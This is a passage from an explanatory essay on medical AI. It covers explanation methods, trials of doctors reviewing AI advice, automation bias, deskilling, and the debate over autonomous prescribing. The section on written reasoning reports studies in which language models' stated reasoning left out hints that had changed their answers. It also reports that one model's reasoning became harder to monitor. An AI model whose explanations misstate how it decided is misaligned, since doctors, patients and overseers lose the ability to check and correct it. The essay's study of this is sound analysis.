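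A doctor could use the attribution to catch a bad input, such as a platelet count from another patient's blood sample. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* points out that laboratory tests don't offer this. Doctors know how a test works in general, but they can't explain an individual result. However, the attribution describes the model, not the patient's body. Platelets may have raised the estimate because they affect how people respond to steroids, or because of an accident in the hospital's records.

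A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the brightest area on a chest X-ray is a plastic tube at the edge, the doctor has good reason to distrust the recommendation. She learns much less when the brightest area is the infected part of the lung, because the model could have reacted to the infection, to fluid or to an old scar in the same place.

Heat maps for the same task can also disagree. Hildt describes a study in which three neural networks classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82%. The researchers explained all three with LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate how a complex one behaves near a single case. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have described some of them inaccurately. A doctor who saw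 only one of the maps would not know that the others differed.

The system could instead show *similar past cases*. Suppose it finds ten similar patients who received a steroid, eight of whom survived, and ten who did not receive one, six of whom survived. The doctor can see at once whether all of them were under 40 or had a different infection. But the model determines which patients count as similar, a difference of two deaths could easily be chance, and doctors may have given steroids to the patients who were already doing better.

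Finally, an LLM could write that the patient's high CRP indicates excessive inflammation, that a steroid would reduce it, and that the patient has no diabetes for the steroid to make worse. The doctor can check these statements against the record, and would notice if the patient had diabetes, but can't tell whether the CRP was the reason for the recommendation. In this example, more than half of the extra benefit came from the combination of CRP with platelets, which the text doesn't mention.

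### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations like these give doctors false assurance. They thought the methods could help developers audit a model over many cases but could not show whether one patient's result was right. They wanted hospitals to rely on thorough testing instead. Hatherley and colleagues disagree, but they list some of the evidence for the critics' view. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring pictures for an untrained network. In another, people reported about as much trust after an explanation that contained no information as after a real one.

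Cynthia Rudin had gone further in 2019, arguing that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions when they could build an interpretable one, which people can read directly. If a post hoc explanation were completely faithful, she reasoned, it would equal the model, and no one would need the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which group her patient is in. Rudin also denies that opaque models are always more accurate. Blackman and Veerapen quote a supporter of this view who says that many of the models that seem most powerful simply fit the benchmark data too closely.

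Her advice is hard to fault when the inputs are a few blood tests and a short formula predicts nearly as well as a neural network. It is much harder to follow for X-rays, where the inputs are millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Her logical argument also proves less than it seems to. The SHAP values for the pneumonia patient leave out nearly everything about the model, but they correctly describe how one output differs from the average. The doctor makes a mistake if she treats them as a full explanation of the model.

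Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on similar grounds. People's explanations of their own judgements often don't match the process that produced them either, yet doctors rely on those explanations anyway. Scientists also learn from simplified models that they know to be false. A study by Julian Senoner and colleagues gives the defence some experimental support. Radiologists who saw heat maps while looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer, and they were better at following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

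The comparison with human explanations is less convincing. A doctor can ask a colleague whether he would still give the steroid if the platelet count were normal, and hold him to the answer. Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that a justification that differs from the real reason can't reliably guide action. If the AI's explanation cites CRP, the doctor will expect the recommendation to change when the CRP falls, but it may not if the model is mostly responding to something else.

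### When the treatment is right for an unknown reason

Suppose steroids work much better in pneumonia patients whose CRP and platelets are both high, because of an immune reaction that nobody has described yet. The AI's recommendation would then be correct, but no doctor could explain why.

SHAP would attribute 3 of the 7 points to platelets. A doctor who knows of no link between platelets and steroids would reasonably suspect an error in the data. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective contained an equally strange pattern, and suspicion of that pattern saved lives. But she can't tell from the attribution whether this pattern is also misleading or reflects a real effect. An interpretable model wouldn't settle the question either, but its rule would be visible, so researchers could test steroids separately in patients with high and normal platelet counts. Someone might also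 delete the rule as nonsense before anyone tested it.

A heat map might highlight a patch of lung that looks normal to every radiologist, which would not help them check the AI's decision. Similar past cases are somewhat more useful because they show outcomes, and a doctor can see that patients like hers survived without knowing why. She would still need a trial to rule out explanations other than the treatment.

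The LLM's written reasoning may be the most misleading. It draws on existing medical writing, so it would probably offer a familiar reason, and the doctor would probably accept it. She would give this patient the right treatment. But if her next patient had a high CRP and a normal platelet count, she would expect the same 8-point benefit, while the model's estimate would be 3 points.

Some developers deliberately make explanations agree with what doctors already believe. He et al. had three specialists review explanations of a neural network's insulin doses, and penalised explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime dose had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination had pushed the next recommended dose down. The specialists considered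 this wrong, since a rise in glucose after a cut in insulin is a reason to give more. In the explanation produced after the team added a constraint, the combination had pushed the dose up.

The constraint changed the explanation but not the dosing network. If the network really had treated the rise in glucose as a reason to give less insulin, the constraint hid a warning from the doctors. But the first explanation was only an estimate, and the second could be more accurate. The main evidence that the constraints helped is that the share of items specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. That doesn't settle which explanation is more accurate, because the ratings measure agreement with doctors, not with the network. A constraint like this would also tend to remove any sign that the network had found something doctors don't know.

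### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, in some cases with help from a deliberately biased model. One version, for example, favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

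Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in a passage on how transparency can backfire. But that drop is measured against having no AI, and it came from the model's bias, whose effect the explanations failed to offset.

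Several later studies measured how much an explanation adds to the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, at low risk of bias.

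*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a similar pattern among 121 participants. They recognised about 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with AI advice. The rate with AI advice was almost the same whether the advice came with figures on the model's performance, feature attributions or similar past cases.

The type of explanation sometimes matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. It also cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts hardly at all.

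He and colleagues found the same split when they tested their explanations of an AI's insulin doses with eight clinicians and 40 cases. The clinicians chose doses on their own, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The second drop, when the explanation was added, was not significant, and some of it could have come from practice because everyone went through the stages in the same order. Confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

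In ten further cases, the team secretly shuffled the explanations so that the contributions no longer matched the inputs. The benefit of the AI's help shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. Clinicians were therefore acting on the explanations, but often couldn't tell when they were nonsense.

The best result for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a *chain of thought*). Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a single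 diagnosis.

Part of this advantage came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. The reasoning had no significant effect when they instead kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. However, this left out the cases where AI advice made the most difference.

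Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model, but their figures on wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning. When they saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, they accepted a wrong one 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether any explanation given was correct. With the list of five, the rate was 63.3% to 80.0%. So the reasoning was safer than the list, but apparently no safer than giving little or no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was incorrect, which suggests that errors in the reasoning had little effect on whether they accepted the diagnosis.

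### Does written reasoning show how a model decided?

Nobody can tell from the text alone whether an LLM's reasoning is faithful, but researchers can test it by adding something to the prompt that should make no difference. If the addition changes the answer, faithful reasoning would mention it.

Turpin and colleagues tested general-purpose models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They suggested a wrong answer in the question, or arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the suggestion or the pattern, and gave other arguments for the wrong answer.

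Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, but greater capability doesn't guarantee reasoning that people can rely on. In September 2026 OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that the monitorability of its model's reasoning had decreased, meaning that someone who reads the reasoning is less able to detect what the model is really doing. A hospital that plans to supervise an LLM by reading its reasoning therefore can't assume that this will get easier with each new version.

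Medical researchers have more often tested whether the reasons are correct. Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a version of GPT-4 on image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same collection that Spitzer and colleagues used. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, but specialists found flaws in its rationale in 35.5% of the cases it got right, most often in how it described the image. A flawed rationale can still be faithful, if the model misread the image and got the answer right by luck, or it can be an invention that had no influence on the answer.

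In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, a fictional clinician's notes changed the models' recommendations. This would be a medical test of faithfulness if researchers also counted how often the models named the notes as a reason when the notes had changed their advice. A hospital could also test stated reasons one at a time. If an LLM writes that it chose a low dose because of poor kidney function, staff can run the same case again with normal kidney function, preferably several times, since answers vary by chance. If the dose never changes, kidney function probably wasn't the reason, unless something else in the record was enough to keep the dose low.

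These tests matter because a persuasive explanation is equally convincing whether or not it is faithful. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research in which patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-written LLM answers, including inaccurate and unsafe ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations, including some written by an LLM, increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. This is worrying for autonomous systems because the patient may be the only person who reads the explanation before treatment starts. A patient with a legal right to an explanation could receive one that is clear and medically sound but unrelated to how the system made its decision.

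Asking doctors whether they trust an AI doesn't reveal how much they rely on it. Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians could express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or wait thirty seconds for it. These measures may make clinicians think harder, but they give them no new information about whether the AI's explanation reflects how it reached its decision.

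### A system that decides by written rules

Another approach is to keep the LLM out of clinical decisions. Atman Health (2026), an American company, is building a system for heart failure in which an LLM reads the records and talks to patients by telephone and chat, while a separate program makes every clinical decision using fixed rules. ADVOCATE, a US government programme for autonomous heart care, is paying for part of the work.

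Heart failure suits this design. Patients need four classes of drug, and doctors introduce and increase them gradually over months, checking kidney function, other laboratory values and blood pressure at each step. Suppose one rule prohibits increasing a certain drug if the patient's potassium is above 5.0 mmol/L, and a patient has a reading of 5.6. The engine keeps the dose the same and records the rule and the reading. This explanation is faithful because the recorded rule is the one that determined the dose. A cardiologist can look up the potassium result and argue that the limit should be 5.5.

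Atman Health says the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat, and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. The number of rules doesn't measure their quality. The company said in November that cardiologists write the criteria. It plans to run the system in shadow mode at one centre before it applies to the FDA. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* reports that another company in the programme, Updoc, also uses rules written by clinicians.

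The design doesn't remove the opaque model. If a patient says by phone that she has stopped one of her tablets, and the LLM records the wrong one, the engine will apply a correct rule to a false fact. A doctor can find this error by comparing the record with the call, which is far easier than tracing a neural network, but somebody has to make the comparison. Rules can also conflict. Nine thousand criteria form about 40 million pairs, and the people who wrote them can't have considered each pair, so they can follow any single decision and still be surprised by how the whole system behaves.

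The engine's main drawback is that it can't find a treatment its developers did not write into it. It would never treat the pneumonia patient's platelets as a reason to give her a steroid, however many lives that might save. An opaque model could still suggest the idea, researchers could test it in a trial, and doctors could then add it to the engine as a rule, but patients would have to wait for the trial.

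Heart failure patients may lose little if a system is limited to established treatments. Atman says that in major registries only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four drug classes, so a system that only applied known treatments could help many people. Joseph Coates would have lost much more, because such a system would have had no rule for the combination he took.

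## Do doctors who review AI decisions catch the errors?

Some hospitals want to use opaque models because they might find treatments that nothing else would. These hospitals usually plan to have a doctor check each decision. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States. They concluded that even healthcare AI marketed as autonomous currently works under near-total human oversight.

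To make treatment safer, a doctor reviewing an AI's decisions has to notice the wrong ones, know what to do instead, and leave the right ones alone. The last task is easy to forget because a hospital is unlikely to investigate when a doctor replaces a good prescription with a slightly worse one.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a share e of an AI's decisions are wrong. The doctor corrects a share c of the wrong decisions, and wrongly changes a share o of the right ones. The error rate after review is then:

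e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

An error counts towards c only if the doctor notices it and knows a better treatment. If she notices 60% of the errors and knows a better treatment in two-thirds of those cases, c is 40%. Suppose she also wrongly changes 2% of the right decisions. The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions.

| AI's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected by the doctor | Introduced by the doctor | Wrong after review |
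|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 (7.8%) |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 (3.2%) |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 206 (2.1%) |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row, but she improves the results only in the top one. She corrects as many errors as she introduces when the AI's error rate, e, equals o / (c + o), which is about 4.8% here. Below that rate, she introduces more errors than she corrects.

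Doctors probably catch a smaller share of the errors as the AI improves, because people find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. If 0.1% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong, a doctor who reviews 50 a day would see a wrong one about once every 20 working days.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, which they aren't. In the 2% row, the doctor corrects 80 errors and introduces 196, so review still reduces total harm if the corrected errors are, on average, more than about 2.5 times as harmful as the new ones. This is plausible if she catches tenfold overdoses and her own mistakes are swaps between adequate blood pressure drugs. In the 0.1% row, the corrected errors would have to be about 50 times as harmful. Review does worst when doctors notice only trivial errors because the dangerous ones look normal.

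The doctor could instead step in only when a decision looks dangerous. She might then correct 20% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, but wrongly change only 0.1% of its right decisions. With an AI error rate of 2%, the final error rate would be 1.7% instead of 3.2%.

Concordance, the rate at which the doctor agrees with the AI, isn't enough to work out c or o. It is about 97% in the 2% row, but high agreement doesn't show that either the AI or the doctor is performing well, because a doctor who approved everything without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

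### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can get closer to real values of c by planting errors in an AI's advice and measuring how often doctors follow them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

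Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Even that figure may overstate how well they caught errors, since some never looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

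The trial showed that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it could not show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

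Doctors do better when they are shown which AI recommendations are likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average accuracy rating from three LLMs of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So some of the physicians without the traffic light probably knew enough to reject the bad advice but didn't. The traffic light wouldn't help with an error that all three rating models shared.

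In both trials, half of the cases contained planted errors, far more than any hospital would tolerate. Physicians who see an obvious mistake in the second case may read the next four more carefully. A doctor whose AI has been right for a month has had no such warning, so she may well catch fewer errors than these physicians did.

The best evidence in favour of review comes from a study of sepsis treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first compared an AI's recommendations with the care that 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions with the AI's advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose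 the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

The AI chose a suboptimal treatment in 68.2% of the decisions and the physicians did so in 43.7%. By the formula, the physicians must have corrected at least 36% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. They still made many errors, and an AI that is wrong this often is the easiest kind to improve on.

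Sivaraman and colleagues also tried less prescriptive advice, meant to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. Physicians who received it chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time, apparently because it gave them less to disagree with than a plain recommendation did.

### Doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone

Other trials have tested whether a doctor and an AI together do better than either alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

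The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though many people concluded from it that doctors had ignored better advice. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write their own, and about a third of them had used a chatbot at most once. The result for GPT-4 alone also came from just three runs of the cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians without AI ran from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to support diagnosis without physician oversight, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in each case.

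Several members of the same group then tried to improve how physicians and the AI worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 physicians using the same written cases and scoring. Their version of GPT-4 made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's assessment, and 85% when they saw its assessment first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either combination.

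The better workflow closed most of the gap, but the physicians didn't measurably improve on the AI's score. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so adding a physician may have raised or lowered the score slightly.

In the group that answered first, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's view. The AI was therefore useful as a reviewer, although physicians sometimes gave up a better answer after seeing its view. The AI's own list of diagnoses was also less independent than it seemed. In a sample of 58 cases, the list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

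The physicians in Everett's study spent more than ten minutes on each case. At that pace, reviewing 50 decisions would take nearly nine hours. A doctor who clears a queue of prescriptions between appointments has less time for each one, and will probably review them less well than these physicians did.

Results for treatment decisions are more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five written cases. Those given GPT-4 scored about 6 percentage points higher than those without it.

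In some tasks, doctors and AI together clearly do better than either alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care for invented intensive care scenarios. Healthcare professionals rated the medical validity as high for an estimated 85.4% of AI drafts revised by physicians, 64.6% of texts written by physicians alone and 53.3% of unedited AI texts. The AI was not better than the physicians at this task, and the physicians could see what was wrong with a draft by reading it.

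### Evidence from real patients

Nearly all of these results come from written cases, in which someone else has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and decided what counts as a right answer. The best evidence from real patients is about finding abnormalities in medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes MASAI, a trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two radiologists per scan. They had 44% less reading to do and wrongly suspected cancer no more often. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), so the extra detections were not offset by more missed cancers.

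MASAI didn't test AI alone, and screening differs from choosing a treatment. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot and judge it herself without knowing the model's reasoning. But Sánchez also cites an experiment in which mammogram readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Review works even more clearly for medical notes. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which puts c, the share of errors caught, at 88% or more. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with her memory of what the patient said. Omissions are harder to catch because reviewers have to notice something that isn't there.

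In a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors copy an LLM chatbot's assessment. According to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't. The researchers consider this compelling evidence against copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and in that case we learn little from the trial about what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

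### Loss of skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse if she stops practising the skill herself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after they began using it to find polyps. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study involved real patients, and a drop of about a fifth would matter. But it wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the drop.

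A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. However, some doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the lasting gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each one.

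However, the two studies may not conflict. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Most of the doctors also did only about 100 colonoscopies with AI, and skills may fade only after years of use. Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, though they studied only six doctors.

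Nobody has run the equivalent study on doctors who approve an AI's prescriptions, but the formula shows how a loss of skill would affect review. If c fell from 40% to 30% and o stayed at 2%, the AI error rate at which review breaks even would rise from 4.8% to about 6.3%. An AI with a 5% error rate would then do better without the doctor.

### The dispute over doctors in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, May 2026) that clinician review moves responsibility for an AI's safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients. They describe an endocrinologist who sees what she thinks is a harmless thyroid cyst, while an AI flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to justify her decision in writing, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if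 the AI was right. They say doctors already short of time and attention can't also be the final guarantors of software whose workings they can't see.

The trials with planted errors support them on the main point, since even physicians trained to distrust LLMs followed bad advice. But flawed review can still be useful. The physicians in the sepsis experiment caught a large share of the bad recommendations, and patients would have been worse off without them. Whether developers escape responsibility as a result is a legal question that the experiments can't settle.

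In August, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took a more radical position in the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They predict that AI alone will outperform both physicians and physicians using AI in cognitive tasks, such as diagnosis, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They think that physician review will make care worse as AI improves. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

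Two of the four stand to gain if they are right, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and his father Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. Neal says Curai was founded to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine.

The essay's reasoning about review is sound within its limits. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time and a doctor corrects 40% of its errors, review reduces the number of errors only if the doctor wrongly changes fewer than about 1 in 2,500 right decisions, and few people are that restrained. Medical Economics reports that the essay cites evidence of "algorithm aversion", a tendency, strongest among experts, to override algorithms even after hearing that they are more accurate. The essay also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a human improved results when the human was better than the AI and worsened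 them when the AI was better.

A second review, of 52 clinical studies, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes what is apparently the same review and adds that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who took over after the AI.

The argument's weak point is the inference that an AI that does better than doctors on average would also do better without them. The sepsis AI was better than doctors across 6,928 patients but significantly worse in complex cases. A hospital that removed its doctors because of the average result would have lost them in the cases where they were most useful. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies behind the essay weren't based on real-world medicine and that its claim remains unproven. Emanuel blames the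 shortage of real-world studies on unresolved questions of regulation, liability and payment. That may be why the evidence is missing, but the claim still needs it. No real system is known to choose treatments correctly 99.9% of the time.

The medical associations take the opposite view. The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors, and the American College of Physicians says it "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The *JAMA* essay quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

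Doctors often perform better with AI than without it, as they did in MASAI and in the trial on managing patients. This supports giving doctors AI, but the case for requiring a doctor wherever AI is used depends on how doctors with AI compare with AI alone. In the diagnostic trials by Goh and Everett, the AI alone scored at least as high as the physicians who used it.

The associations have a better argument, which the written cases leave out. A framework that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published in August makes physicians responsible for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. For example, a patient may prefer a slightly less effective drug that doesn't make him drowsy at work, and that preference may not be in his record. Review can also help clinicians notice that a patient is due for a follow-up visit, which one prescriber in the survey by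 LaRocco and colleagues said happens through refill requests. These are good reasons to keep a doctor involved in a patient's care, but someone can ask about preferences and side effects without approving every prescription.

### When the doctor can't follow the decision

The reviewers in these studies mostly judged familiar decisions. A critical care physician knows roughly how much fluid a sepsis patient should get, so an odd dose stands out. It is much harder for her to review a treatment the AI chose because of a pattern nobody has described.

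Normally a doctor detects errors by comparing the AI's decision with her own. But the two will differ both when the AI has correctly learned something she doesn't know and when it has learned something false from the records. The disagreement gives her very little evidence of which has happened. She can still check for known dangers, such as an allergy or a toxic dose, and this is worth doing. But if the treatment passes those checks, she can only defer to the AI or refuse.

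If the doctor can't tell the AI's right choices from its wrong ones and refuses a share r of all of them, then c and o in the formula both equal r, and the error rate after review is e + r(1 − 2e). Suppose 70 of 100 novel choices are better than the usual treatment and 30 are worse. If she accepts them all, 30% of the final decisions are wrong. If she refuses half at random, 50% are wrong, and if she refuses them all, 70% are. Her review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

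She may still be right to refuse, because accepting a bad choice can do more harm than refusing a good one. Suppose each good choice lowers the patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points and each bad one raises it by 6. Accepting all 100 would on average prevent 1.4 deaths and cause 1.8, so she should refuse them all. But she reaches this conclusion from the AI's overall record, not from anything about the individual patient. The hospital could apply the same conclusion as a general rule, without asking her to review each case.

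Doctors are more likely to defer to the AI than to catch its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people rely on an AI's output more as it gets harder to check. An explanation from the AI would help only if it accurately described how the AI reached its decision, and even then the doctor might not be able to tell whether the pattern the AI relied on was real.

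The existing trials can't measure how well doctors review AI treatment decisions they can't follow, because the trials score answers against what experts already believe. A doctor who rejected a treatment better than any the experts know would be scored as correct.

LaRocco and colleagues asked their 136 prescribers what they would want from an AI that prescribes alone. Two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit it unless the AI stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold. They rated the safety of such an AI at 3.7 if its confidence was calibrated and 2.1 if it wasn't, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better than an AI that doesn't pass cases on. Calibrated means that decisions made with 90% confidence turn out right about 90% of the time. The prescribers didn't agree on who should set the threshold, but only 5.3% would leave it to the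 AI companies.

The survey also distinguished two reasons for low confidence. When the evidence doesn't favour any of several reasonable treatments, 71% of the prescribers wanted to see the competing options, and 15.3% wanted the patient's data with no recommendation. When the AI has seen too few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted the options, and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. Many prescribers would apparently rather decide by themselves than look at a suggestion they can't judge, which is a sensible defence against automation bias.

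Most of the respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think the survey probably attracted people with negative views. The survey also measured clinicians' preferences rather than their performance, and they might make more errors without the recommendation than with it.

A confidence threshold only partly solves the problem of novel treatments. If the AI's confidence is too low and it withholds its suggestion, the patient gets the usual treatment, avoiding a bad suggestion but also missing a good one. A model can also have high confidence in a pattern that is an accident of its training data, like the apparent protection that asthma gave pneumonia patients. Its confidence could be well calibrated across thousands of ordinary prescriptions but far too high for the few unusual ones. Those unusual prescriptions would pass the threshold, and no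 doctor would see them before the patient took the drug.

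## What can replace a doctor's review of every case?

An AI that prescribes on its own saves doctors little time if a doctor still reads every prescription. If nobody reads them all, something else has to find the bad ones or limit the harm they do. Utah is reducing doctors' review in stages, and its pilots are the best available test of what can replace that review.

### Utah's prescription renewals

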